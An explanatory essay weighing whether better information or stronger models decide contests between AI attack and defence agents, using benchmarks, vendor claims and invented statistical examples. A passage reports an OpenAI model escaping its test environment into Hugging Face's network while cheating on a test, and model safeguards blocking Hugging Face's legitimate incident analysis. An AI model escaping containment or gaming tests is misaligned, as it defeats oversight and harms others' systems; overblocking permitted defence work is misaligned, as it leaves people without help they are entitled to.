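# Does better information or a stronger model decide the contest between AI attackers and AI defenders?

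## What is in dispute, and what do "context" and "capability" mean?

Attackers and defenders of computer systems now both use AI agents, which are language models that operate software tools and work through many steps on their own. Attackers use them to find and exploit weaknesses in software, while defenders use them to find and fix those weaknesses first and to catch anyone who still gets in. Security specialists disagree about what decides this contest. Some expect defenders to win because their AI can study the system from the inside. Others expect the side with the stronger model to win, because a strong enough model will find out whatever information it lacks.

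Suppose a wholesaler runs a web application where customers log in and download their invoices. One page checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor, so any customer could read any other customer's invoices. The wholesaler's AI and an intruder's AI are both looking for this mistake. The wholesaler's AI has the source code, the records of past requests and a map of the company's network, while the intruder's AI has the web address and perhaps an ordinary customer account.

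### The flaw from inside and from outside

The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that somebody could misuse. An exploit is a working way of misusing it. An attacker can exploit some flaws within a minute of noticing them, while others sit in code that no visitor's request ever reaches. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's provider does not yet know about, so called because the provider has had zero days to patch it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, glossary). Google's threat researchers have documented the first known zero-day exploit built entirely with AI, according to deSouza's *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage* (2026).

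The wholesaler's AI does white-box testing, which means it can read the source code. *White Box Testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as testing with "explicit and substantial knowledge" of the internal structure. The intruder's AI does black-box testing, in which the tester can only send requests and watch what comes back. Grey-box testing lies in between, with "some knowledge" of the inside, according to NIST's *focused testing* entry. An intruder is doing grey-box testing if they have an old design document from a former contractor, or if they recognise that the wholesaler built its shop on a public open-source package.

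Penetration testing, where people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points, can be any of these. NIST's *penetration testing* entry gives one definition in which assessors use all available documentation, including source code, and another in which they mimic real-world attackers. A success rate therefore means little unless we know how much the tester could see, and Bengio and colleagues warn that results from tests with source code do not reliably carry over to attacks without it.

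The records of past requests are part of the wholesaler's telemetry, the logs and sensor records that its own systems produce. An AI can work out from the code that a customer could open a stranger's invoice, but it needs telemetry to find out that one account opened four thousand such invoices on Tuesday night.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes how this loop works when an agent looks for vulnerabilities. The model guesses at a possible vulnerability, uses a tool to test the guess (by searching files, following data through the program or running code), and revises the guess based on the result. At the end it typically writes a report giving the type of vulnerability, its location in the code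 and the path that leads to it.

The loop needs software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, to supply information, run the tools and collect the results. The harness and the model can come from different developers. For example, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, succeeded on 84.5% of the tasks in CyberGym when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work. CyberGym is a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce real vulnerabilities from source code.

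### Context and its quality

Engineers use "context" for everything a model has in front of it when it produces its next output, including its instructions, tool descriptions and conversation history. In the dispute over AI attackers and defenders, the word means only the information an AI has in front of it about one particular system. For the wholesaler, that means source code, network layout, logs, credentials and business rules. It does not include the general knowledge that web applications often lack ownership checks. A model learns that in training and can use it against any target, so it counts as part of the model's capability.

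Business rules are easy to overlook. For example, the wholesaler might let accounting firms open all their clients' invoices, and this rule may not appear anywhere in the code. An AI that has all the code but not the rule cannot tell whether an accountant reading forty companies' invoices is a software flaw, a theft or routine work.

The quality of context is separate from its quantity, and adding more does not always help. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which a model gets worse at recalling any given part of the text in front of it as the amount of text grows. The advice that follows is to find the smallest set of highly informative material that does the job. Context can also be incomplete (the code without the server settings), out of date (a network map from before the last move), irrelevant (ten thousand log lines about printer errors) or false.

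The last of these matters more in security than elsewhere, because an opponent may have written some of what the AI reads. *ATOBench* (2026) tests this by comparing how penetration-testing agents behave on honest targets and on targets that return deceptive evidence. Defenders face the same problem, because their logs record what visitors send, including intruders.

### Capability, and the blurred border

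Capability is what a model achieves when information, tools and budget stay fixed. The definition holds these fixed because nobody observes a model alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Researchers can measure the difference between two models in the same harness with the same information.

A comparison that changes several things at once can't isolate the effect of any one of them. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares two generations of the penetration-testing system PentestGPT. The older ran the model Kimi K2.5 with a human operator in the loop, and the newer runs Claude Opus 4.8 autonomously. The paper states that comparisons between the two describe a change in capability but not its cause, because the model and the system design both differ.

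Even with careful definitions, the line between context and capability is blurry. If the wholesaler's code fills forty thousand files and the flaw is in one of them, an engineer might write a rule into the harness that gives the model the invoice page's file. The harness has then supplied the context. Or the model might list the folders, guess from their names where the invoice code is, and open the same file itself. It then has the same context, but used its own capability to get it. Anthropic describes agents that work in this second way, holding only file paths and search queries and loading the contents when they need them, and expects stronger models to need less and less human curation.

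*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) shows how far apart an agent's skills at reconnaissance (gathering information about a target before an attack) and exploitation can be. It tested five open-source penetration-testing agents on 50 web vulnerabilities. When given accurate information about the vulnerability, the agents succeeded in up to 90% of cases. When they had to find the vulnerabilities themselves, they located only about half, mainly because they failed to make sense of the messy output from their probing. An end-to-end black-box score would have combined the two skills, and a reader could have mistaken weak reconnaissance for weak exploitation.

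Context and capability are also hard to separate in defensive agents. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes an agent for analysing security incidents that extracts the relevant parts of logs before reasoning further. With that agent, newer models did significantly better than older ones, especially on the more complex tasks. This may be partly because better models are better at picking out the right lines of a log.

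It helps to distinguish what an AI is allowed to access from what it selects. Permission to read the repository is an advantage in context, whatever the model. Choosing the right file within it is capability if the model does the choosing. The distinction is harder to apply in a case central to the dispute, where an attacker's AI uses its capability to break in and copy the source code, which then gives it context.

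### What is neither

Some factors, such as the amount of computing each side uses, affect the outcome but are neither context nor capability. The same model with the same files will often do better if it can reason for longer or make more attempts, so a side that just uses more computing may appear to have the better model.

Harness design is another factor. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) tested something close to the wholesaler's case. They built 20 deliberately vulnerable services, each with one known flaw, and had agents examine every service with and without its source code. The live service was reachable in both modes. Across 600 runs they varied the model and how the agents divided up the work, but kept the prompts, tools and budget per run fixed. A central planner that pursued only its top guess produced a confirmed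 finding in 36.7% of runs, compared with 64.2% for three independent workers whose best result counted. That 27.5-point difference from organisation alone was nearly as large as the 34.3-point difference from source code access, so a comparison that ignores the harness can be badly wrong.

Some of that harness effect comes from spending more, though. By the paper's figures, a run with three workers cost about nine cents and a run with a single agent about three cents, and the single agent reached 50.8%.

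The last is authority to act, meaning whether the defender's AI may install a patch or disconnect a server without waiting for approval. In a note added in September 2026 to *Who Will AI Help More* (2023), the security writer Miessler wrote that the bureaucracy around defenders is now the biggest source of the attackers' advantage.

### What the defender has to do

"Defence" covers several jobs that rely on different information. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the research, sorts them into categories including vulnerability detection, repair and hardening, intrusion detection, and incident response. NIST's *incident response* life cycle separates detecting, responding and recovering, which happen during an incident, from protective work, which is part of wider preparation.

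| Task | What the defender's AI works from | What an intruder's AI typically has |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Source code, settings, design documents, business rules | The running application, and the code if it is public |
| Patching | The same, plus tests and a record of what else depends on the code | The patch itself, if the defender publishes it |
| Detecting intrusion | Live telemetry and a picture of normal activity | Its own traffic and whatever it can observe after getting in |
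| Investigating | Alerts, stored logs, copies of disks from affected machines | Full knowledge of what it did itself |
| Responding | Network layout, ownership of each machine, which services the business can spare | Whatever it has mapped so far |

Attacking and defending AIs race to find the same flaws. But when a defender investigates a break-in, the intruder starts with better information, because it knows which machines it touched and the defender has to work this out from traces. *SecRespond* (2026) sets this task in a practice network, where an agent receives disk snapshots taken after the break-in and has to report how to detect the attack and repair the damage.

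Context and capability can both matter within a single task. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand (2026) gave five models system audit logs from more than 50 scenarios, some malicious and some harmless. Their tasks ranged from sorting alerts to spotting persistence, the foothold an intruder leaves in order to return. Results varied with the size of the models and the form of the log data they received.

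### The two theses

The weak form of the context thesis is that between two AIs with comparable models, the one with better context on the system has the advantage. Google Cloud makes roughly this claim when it writes that defenders have the same AI capabilities as attackers plus "the full business context that adversaries lack". The strong form is that a defender whose AI has good context on its systems wins even against an attacker with a stronger model. deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products business, leans toward the strong form in describing a "decisive defender's advantage". Miessler limited the claim to defenders whose AI is fully aware of its surroundings.

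The weak form of the capability thesis is that when two AIs have the same context, the one with the stronger model has the advantage. The strong form is that the side with the stronger model wins even when its opponent has much better context, because the model will discover, infer or steal what it lacks. The forum post *the dual use gap* questions the slogan "good AI will defend against bad AI", which depends on a similar claim if the good AI also has to be the more capable one.

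A person can hold both weak forms. The strong forms predict different winners when the defender has the better information and the attacker has the better model, but both predict that the defender wins when it has both advantages.

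## Why do some expect information to win, and others the stronger model?

The context argument in its present form dates from July 2023, when Miessler predicted that AI would help attackers more at first and defenders more in the long run. His reason was "Context wins", meaning that whoever sees the most of a target, and best keeps that picture in mind, finds its weaknesses fastest and can then exploit or fix them.

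He argued that a company produces more events and changes than its staff can follow, so defending it well takes software that understands the company as a whole. He expected language models to become that software, but in 2023 they couldn't yet do the job. In the meantime, attackers would have the advantage, because they could automate attacks using public information while the defenders' AI still had no information about its own network, applications and users. He expected this phase to last 3 to 5 years. After that, the defenders' AI would have an up-to-date picture of the company from the inside, and attackers would "always be behind" because they lacked it.

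The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, quoted this conclusion and added "I agree". One of his readers, Clive Robinson, objected that the claim should begin with "All other things being equal". That condition turns it into the weak form of the context thesis, which is much easier to accept. The second half of Miessler's own sentence also concerns how well a model holds a picture in mind, which is a matter of capability.

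Two companies that sell defensive products made bolder claims in 2026. deSouza contrasts an attacker who can only probe from outside with a defender who knows where every asset is, how the applications behave and which team owns them. His article then presents Google AI Threat Defense, a product meant to bring this knowledge together. Sooraj Shah of Aikido, which sells security testing, responded to alarm about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, in *The cybersecurity doomerism around Mythos doesn't match what we see*. Shah argues that context, rather than capability, limits AI attackers, and that the balance has not tipped toward them.

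Researchers outside the industry make parts of the same case. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected nine arguments for a defender's advantage, including defenders' ability to observe their own networks, and nine for an attacker's. He declines to say which side AI will favour overall. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expects a short window for attackers and then a lasting defensive advantage in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. One reason is that security vendors can train defensive models on their huge collections of clients' telemetry, a use of telemetry that counts as capability.

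The context argument depends on four assumptions: the defender has the information, the defender's AI can use it, the information improves the results, and the attacker cannot easily get it. People who expect the stronger model to win have a counterargument to each.

### Does the defender know its own systems?

Defenders can put sensors on anything they own. Lohn says they can watch anything that enters the network, any process on its machines and any user's behaviour. There is usually too much to watch all of it, but they can choose almost any part, and they don't have to hide while they look.

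Network owners may not know everything they have. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who said when he led the US National Security Agency's offensive hacking team that his people put in the time to know a network "better than the people who designed it". Joyce explained that the owners know which technologies they intended to use, while his team knew which ones were in use. The wholesaler's network map, for example, might leave out a test server that somebody set up for a trade fair and forgot. The wholesaler's AI, working from the map, would never check that server, but an intruder scanning the network might well find it.

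Even deSouza writes that companies' knowledge of their own systems used to be scattered across disconnected security tools. Owning data is therefore less useful than having it in a form an AI can access and use, and getting it into that form costs money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at "trailing-edge" organisations and points out that any theory in which investment favours the defender assumes that companies will invest.

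Joyce's remark seriously weakens this premise, but it gives little support to the view that the stronger model wins. His team beat the owners by spending time gathering information, so the side with better information still won, but that side was the attacker.

### Can the defender's AI use what it has?

Miessler wrote in 2023 that language models were "nowhere near ready" to handle the context of an entire company. That was why he expected attackers to have a head start, so his estimate of 3 to 5 years is a forecast about model capability. The context argument therefore holds only if models are capable enough to use the context.

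The capability side objects that a model below that minimum wastes good information. Security teams already throw away much of their data because it would overwhelm the people reading it. AI can take in far more, but Lohn notes that it has long been better at ingesting data than at making sense of it. Suppose the wholesaler's AI has both the log showing one account opening four thousand invoices and the rule that accounting firms may open their clients' invoices. A weak model might combine the two wrongly and file the theft as routine bookkeeping.

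Data problems remain common in practice. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that experts named data quality and privacy among the challenges for defenders using AI, along with cost, a lack of skills and trouble fitting the tools into existing systems.

A stronger model may not remove all of this. Lohn warns that making models more complex has historically given attackers more ways to deceive them.

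The dispute over this premise depends on how much more a stronger model can get out of the same company information. If each better model keeps getting noticeably more, the objection is serious. If a fairly modest model can already use the information well enough, and extra capability adds little, those who expect information to win can accept the objection and keep nearly all of their argument.

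### How far does information take you?

Shah reports that in Aikido's own testing, agents with source code found seven times as many critical and high-severity issues as agents with limited access to it. Shah adds that without enough context, even the most advanced models do no better than lightweight open-source ones. The second claim matters more to the dispute because it compares models, but Shah gives no figures for it.

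Shah's other example is the compromise of Axios, a software package that many developers build into their own programs. The attacker took over a maintainer's account, added a new dependency (another package that Axios would install) and published an update. Scanners had no known flaw or malicious pattern to match. An organisation that knew what its packages do and what a normal update looks like would have had grounds to question the change. The example supports the case for context, but it concerns noticing an attack, and finding or exploiting flaws may depend on different things.

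Some steps in exploitation need skill that no document supplies. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript code, and asked them to write working exploits in six scenarios with different protections and goals. Agents running GPT-5.2 solved all six, while agents running Opus 4.5 solved four. Both had the source code, so access to it doesn't explain the difference. Token use may explain some of it, since Heelan usually limited each run to 30 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), and GPT-5.2 used 50 million on the hardest task. But GPT-5.2 solved that task with a method that Heelan had never seen written down.

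The security company Forescout also found that results depended on the model. A year before its latest tests, 93% of the models it tried failed to develop exploits. In the latest tests, half the models could produce working exploits on their own, and all of them completed the vulnerability research tasks.

Whether information or skill matters more depends on the flaw. The wholesaler's invoice mistake takes almost no skill to exploit, so an attacker needs little more than to know about it. A memory error in a well-protected browser takes much more skill, and an attacker can know exactly where it is and still fail to exploit it.

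### Can the attacker get the information cheaply?

The best-known attack on this premise is in Thomas and Erin Ptacek's essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published on 30 March 2026. They argue that a leading model already encodes enormous knowledge of how software fits together "before you feed it a single token of context", including how the parts of the Linux operating system connect and every documented type of flaw. They also think keeping source code secret helps little, writing that "no defense looks flimsier now than closed source code". Software companies usually ship programs in compiled form, as instructions for a machine, but models are good at translating those instructions back into something readable or reasoning about them directly.

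This is convincing for software that an attacker can get a copy of, such as a browser, a phone's operating system or the program inside a router. But the wholesaler's application runs on the wholesaler's own servers and visitors see only its responses, so an attacker has no copy to translate. A model can guess at the missing ownership check, but it has to test the guess with requests that the wholesaler can log. It also can't learn about a private arrangement with an accounting firm from general knowledge.

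The essay's demonstrations also involve code that was already available. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini told the Ptaceks how he had Claude search the files of software projects, and it found a serious flaw in one of them, the publishing system Ghost. Anyone can download Ghost, so an attacker's AI and a defender's AI start with the same code. The result shows that privileged access gives defenders little advantage with open-source software, but it doesn't show that a model can work out hidden information.

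Shah concedes that AI will make context easier to acquire, that the defender's advantage isn't permanent, and that attackers may benefit first from new models. Shah still holds that models will never match the clarity that comes from direct access to code, credentials and business logic. Attackers can also get this information in other ways, including theft, and how quickly they can do so affects how long the defender's advantage lasts.

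### The argument for the stronger model

The capability argument depends on three premises: that a contest mostly requires general skill, which a model can apply to different targets; that models can turn this skill into results without an insider's help; and that models improve faster than organisations can adapt. These premises support a victory for attackers only if attackers also have the better model.

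The Ptaceks base the first premise on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton reviewed decades of attempts to build human expertise into AI systems and concluded that the amount of data and computing had mattered far more. The Ptaceks expect the same in security. They write that researchers have spent a fifth of their time on computer science and the rest on enormous jigsaw puzzles, and that "now everybody has a universal jigsaw solver".

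They add an economic argument that doesn't depend on which side has better information. Hospitals, regional banks and makers of cheap routers have been fairly safe because experts who could break a browser had more valuable targets to spend a month on. Once that kind of attention costs almost nothing, attackers can target everything, and many of these systems are slow to patch because someone has to visit them in person.

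The experienced researchers the Ptaceks consulted all agreed with the direction of the forecast, but not with its strength. One thought that layered protections would keep exploits difficult even after flaws became easy to find, and that people who could supply agents with good analysis tools would have the advantage. Another doubted that models could reproduce the many techniques that have never been documented. Jericho (2026) replied in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* that Thomas Ptacek is right but had left out another major change in how people use AI for security research.

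Heelan explains why a model might not need an insider. An agent can work through a problem alone if it can try things and check quickly and accurately whether they worked. Exploit writing allows both, since an exploit either works or doesn't. Heelan concludes that attackers will soon be limited by how many tokens they can afford over time, rather than by how many hackers they employ. Model capability is only part of his argument, because he assumes a baseline of ability and expects spending to decide the outcome above it.

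Heelan is also less sure about what happens inside a live network, and thinks his experiments provide less information about that kind of work. An agent attacking a copy of a program can fail a thousand times without consequence, but an intruder moving through a company's machines can lose all its access after one wrong step if the defender notices.

Officials have mostly attributed the changing risk to better models. In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about risk could go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Schneier, who had endorsed Miessler's forecast on 2 October 2025, published a much more pessimistic essay eight days later with Heather Adkins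 and Gadi Evron, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They wrote that growing AI capabilities threaten to tip a balance that already favours attackers, and described later phases in which networks might find and repair their own flaws. The two positions are consistent if attackers gain first, as Miessler had predicted.

Lohn gives a more direct reason to favor the attacker. Specialists commonly believe that the best attackers can get into any target if they have enough time. If so, an AI attacker at expert level would often beat an AI defender at the same level. But he adds that this depends on a supply of undiscovered flaws, and that defenders using AI at scale might find and fix most of them, or build more systems whose security they can prove.

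Capability may not be a single quantity either. Maschmeyer argues that attack depends on creativity and deception, which he thinks models do badly, while defence depends on fast and accurate detection, which he thinks they do well. The same improvement in models could then help the two sides by different amounts. He points to the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face's own AI agents helped to catch it. The case supports his view that models are weak at stealth, but the model did get into the network, and it had been trying to cheat on a test.

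The capability side has commercial interests as well. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the government contractor Booz Allen, declares that "The Model Has Become the Attacker" and urges the United States to speed up its AI offence and defence. But the same report says that the real unit of risk is the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy, which is a much weaker claim than that the model decides the contest.

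### When both sides use the same model

Those who expect information to win argue mainly that a stronger model gives no advantage if both sides have it. An attacker and a defender can often subscribe to the same service or download the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The Ptaceks expect openly available Chinese models to trail the leading ones by about nine months. If the models are equal, the advantage must come from something else, and the defender's inside information is the obvious candidate.

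A commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders can use comparable tools, the advantage will shift to wherever humans still add something. Its examples are niche skills, operations that combine computers with physical systems, and insider threats. An insider who helps the attacker can hand over the information that the defender was relying on.

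Defenders may even have the stronger model inside their own networks. Lohn observes that they can install as much computing power as they can afford. An intruder has to run a small model on the victim's machines or keep sending data out to a bigger one, and either may reveal the intrusion. Defenders lose this advantage when the attacker works elsewhere, for example on a downloaded copy of open-source software.

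Defenders can also lose access to leading models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July intrusion with Anthropic's models during the incident, the models' safeguards against misuse blocked this legitimate work, according to Maschmeyer, and the company had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

Some policy proposals would create a model gap on purpose. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out how AI developers could give defenders better access than attackers to models with security skills. That is worth doing only if a difference between models matters, so the proposal fits the capability thesis better, even though its aim is for defenders to win. The Five Eyes agencies' concern that hostile states may catch up with American AI also makes sense only if such a difference matters, though for now the defender may well have the better model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says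 that the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards.

*The dual use gap* argues that even when attackers and defenders have identical models, their equal gains don't cancel out, because the whole contest speeds up and a small mistake, such as one compromised account, does more damage. Organisations without good defensive AI would then be worse off than before. In capture-the-flag contests where AI agents attacked and defended at the same time, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no significant difference between the sides once defenders had to keep their services running. Small schools and solo software maintainers usually aren't as well defended as the teams in those contests, since many of them have no agent defending them.

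### Miessler's forecast in 2026

Miessler's range of three to five years from July 2023 runs from July 2026 to July 2028. He called it a guess and applied it only to the "most savvy" organisations, with others taking much longer. The forecast implies that the best-prepared defenders should start to pull ahead during this window, but it doesn't require most defenders to be ahead by now.

The first half of the forecast has held up reasonably well. In March 2026 the security veterans Kevin Mandia, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them, and they expected conditions to favour attackers for about two years (Otto 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Schneier and Raghavan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* that defence would "eventually, probably" have the advantage,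 perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. They were most hopeful about phones, browsers and large internet services, which are easy to patch, and least hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The NCSC had predicted that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more frequent and more intense. But Martin notes that although software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

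A few people think that the defenders' phase has already begun. The security researcher Mikko Hyppönen said in April 2026 that defenders are ahead, according to *cybersecurity defenders might actually be winning*, a post by Upwind, a vendor that agrees with him. deSouza cites a customer, the bank Morgan Stanley, which he says cut its window for dealing with threats from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. That is a cut of about 97%, while deSouza puts the fall in detection time at 99.9%, so the figures presumably measure different things. Morgan Stanley is the kind of organisation that Miessler had in mind. But it replaced its fragmented tools with a new platform, which changed its information, models and automation together, and we can't infer from its faster response how it would fare against an attacker with a better model.

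Galina Antova, who runs the defensive AI startup Kai, put the turning point later. In November 2026 she said that attackers had the upper hand, but that advances in leading models could give defenders a "permanent advantage" within 12 to 18 months (Alspach, 2026, *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months*). That would be between November 2027 and May 2028, just inside Miessler's window. She expects the change to come from better models, given enough investment in defence, whereas Miessler expected it to come from better context.

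The attackers' lead so far is weak evidence for the context thesis, because it has other possible explanations. Miessler predicted this lead on the grounds that defenders' AI would lack information about its own environment, but in a September 2026 update Miessler blamed bureaucracy. Chismon explains it by saying that defensive work has no clear signal of success and that a mistaken fix can take down a live system. Someone who believed only in stronger models could also have predicted an early lead for attackers, because attackers can adopt each new model without a committee's approval.

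If well-informed defenders started beating attackers who had equal or better models, as the second half of the forecast predicts, that would be better evidence. But it would be hard to recognise at present. GAO found in November 2026 that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

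## What would it mean for one factor to decide the contest?

Someone who says that information, or the stronger model, "decides" the contest might mean any of three things:

- An extra unit of that factor improves a side's chances more than an extra unit of the other.
- In a particular set of tests, differences in that factor explain more of the variation in results.
- When actual attackers meet actual defenders, that factor is what separates them.

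One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Stratton and Thor (2026), in *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects*, give the example of schooling and wages. If every worker had the same education, education would explain none of the variation in wages, nor the difference in wages between any two workers, even if an extra year of school raised wages a lot. The same could be true of AI models if attackers and defenders all used the same one.

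### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that the defender's chances follow this formula:

log-odds that the defender wins = a + b × (defender's model − attacker's model) + c × (defender's information − attacker's information)

The defender's odds are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean an even contest, and positive log-odds favour the defender. Models are measured in generations and information in levels of access. An intruder with only the wholesaler's web address is at level 0, an AI that also has the source code is at level 1, and an AI that has the logs and business rules as well is at level 2. The number a represents any advantage unrelated to models or information.

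Let a be 0, b be 1.5 and c be 0.8. These values are pure invention and only show how the formula behaves. The defender's chances of winning are then:

| Attacker's model | Equal information | Defender one level ahead | Defender two levels ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the defender's | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| One generation stronger | 18% | 33% | 52% |
| Two generations stronger | 5% | 10% | 20% |

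One model generation multiplies the odds of winning by about 4.5 and one level of access by about 2.2, so a generation of capability matters more than a level of information. But when both sides have equal models, the model term is zero and only information gives either side an advantage. In that sense information decides every contest between equal models, although a defender who is two levels of access ahead still loses 17% of the time.

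The weak forms of both theses are true here, because b and c are both positive. The strong forms depend on the size of the gaps. A two-level lead in information adds 1.6 to the log-odds, enough to make up for a model that is one generation behind but not two. Two people could therefore agree about how much each factor matters and still disagree about who will win, because they disagree about how far ahead attackers' models will be.

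Economists have used this kind of formula for other conflicts. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared contests that depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts with contests that depend on the difference. A side that commits nothing against an opponent that commits something always loses in the ratio version, but keeps some chance of winning in the difference version. Hirshleifer thought the difference version suited conflicts where there are places to hide, information is imperfect and the winning side gets tired or distracted. Those conditions describe a computer break-in fairly well, but he was writing about resources such as troops, and model generations may not behave the same way.

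In the difference version, an extra advantage changes the chance of winning most when the contest is close. One more level of information raises the defender's chance from 50% to 69% in an even contest, but only from about 1% to 2% against an attacker whose model is three generations stronger.

### Per unit of what?

Whether capability matters more per unit than information depends on how we define the units. If we had made each "level" of access twice as large, c would be 1.6 and information would matter more per unit, even though the contest itself would be the same.

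Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, imagines a farmer who can buy better fertiliser or a better breed of plant. In one pair of upgrades that cost the same, the fertiliser adds 7.5 units of height and the breed adds 2.5. In another pair, the fertiliser adds 3 and the breed adds 5. Northcott concludes that neither factor is stronger in any absolute sense, because which one adds more height depends on which upgrades the farmer is comparing.

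The wholesaler can make the same comparison. Suppose it starts evenly matched with its attackers and can afford either a model one generation better or two more levels of access for its current model. By the formula, the better model gives it an 82% chance of winning and the extra access gives it 83%. If the same money bought only one more level of access, the chance would be 69%, and the wholesaler should buy the better model.

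### Why tests of similar models favour information

Suppose two research teams run experiments in a world where the formula holds. Each team has two settings for the models and two for information, and tries every combination equally often.

In the first team's experiment, the attacker's model is a tenth of a generation ahead of the defender's or a tenth behind, and the defender has an information lead of zero or two levels. Information explains 97% of the variation in log-odds and the models explain 3%. In the second team's experiment, the attacker's model is a full generation ahead or behind, and the defender's information lead is zero or one level. The models now explain 93% of the variation and information explains 7%. Both teams' calculations are correct, and b and c were the same in both experiments.

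A test of near-equal models will always make information look dominant, as long as information varies in the test and has some effect. This is an example of range restriction, which happens when a factor varies less in a sample than in the population researchers want to know about. The test can still be good evidence that information helps, but it can't show that a large difference between models would matter little.

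The biologist Richard Lewontin made this point about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted as Lewontin 2006). Genes may explain little of the variation in a trait because they hardly affect it, or because everyone in the population has the same ones. Lewontin showed that an analysis of variation cannot distinguish these cases. Experiments have this problem too. Stratton and Thor point out that the share of variation a factor explains in an experiment reflects the settings the experimenters chose.

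Data from real companies has a different weakness, which is that defenders with excellent information may also be the ones that can afford the best models and staff. An analysis could then attribute the effects of all three to information. In a study of American schools that Stratton and Thor reanalysed, class size predicted 8% of the variation in reading scores but caused only 3% of it.

Researchers can try to correct for range restriction, but a bad correction can change which factor appears strongest. This happened in research on hiring, where psychologists compare general mental ability with measures specific to the job. The usual estimates came from a 1998 review, which put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put it at 0.31, while the estimate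 for structured interviews fell only from 0.51 to 0.42, making them the strongest predictor. Newer data explained some of the changes, but earlier researchers had also applied large corrections to studies of current employees, where the range was usually not very restricted. Sackett and colleagues advise against correcting without a sound basis for estimating the restriction. For AI attackers and defenders, that basis would require knowing how far apart the two sides' models are in real attacks.

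A study can restrict the range of information instead. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical game in which an AI lab chooses when to give attackers and defenders its new model. In this game, the defender's welfare depends on the gap in capability between the two sides rather than on the level they share. We can't use this result to judge whether a capability gap matters more than an information gap, because everyone in the game can see exactly how far the other side has got, and the game has no separate measure of how well each side knows the target.

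### Complements and substitutes

The formula adds the effects of models and information together, but the value of information may depend on the model that uses it. Below are two invented sets of success rates for a defender's AI, such as the share of known flaws that it finds. In the first, models and information are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the defender also has the other:

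| Complements | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 30% |
| Strong model | 40% | 80% |

In the second they are substitutes, so having one makes the other less valuable:

| Substitutes | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 60% |
| Strong model | 60% | 70% |

The interaction is the difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* calculates it as the success rate with both treatments, minus the rates with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. For the complements this is 80 − 30 − 40 + 20, or +30 percentage points. For the substitutes it is 70 − 60 − 60 + 20, or −30 points.

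If information and model strength are complements, a defender should plan to buy both. Information adds 40 points to the strong model but only 10 to the weak one, so a company that spends its whole budget on collecting logs for a weak model will gain little. A defender that can afford only one purchase for now should buy the strong model first and information next. If the two are substitutes, either purchase takes the defender from 20% to 60%, and the other then adds only 10 points. The defender should buy whichever is cheaper and probably spend the rest on something else, such as installing patches faster.

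The arguments for the two theses rest on different assumptions about whether capability and context are complements or substitutes. Miessler treated them as complements when he wrote that language models weren't yet ready to use a whole company's context. The claim that a strong model will discover or infer what it lacks implies that they are substitutes, at least for attackers. As models improve, a defender's private information becomes more valuable if the two are complements and less valuable if they are substitutes.

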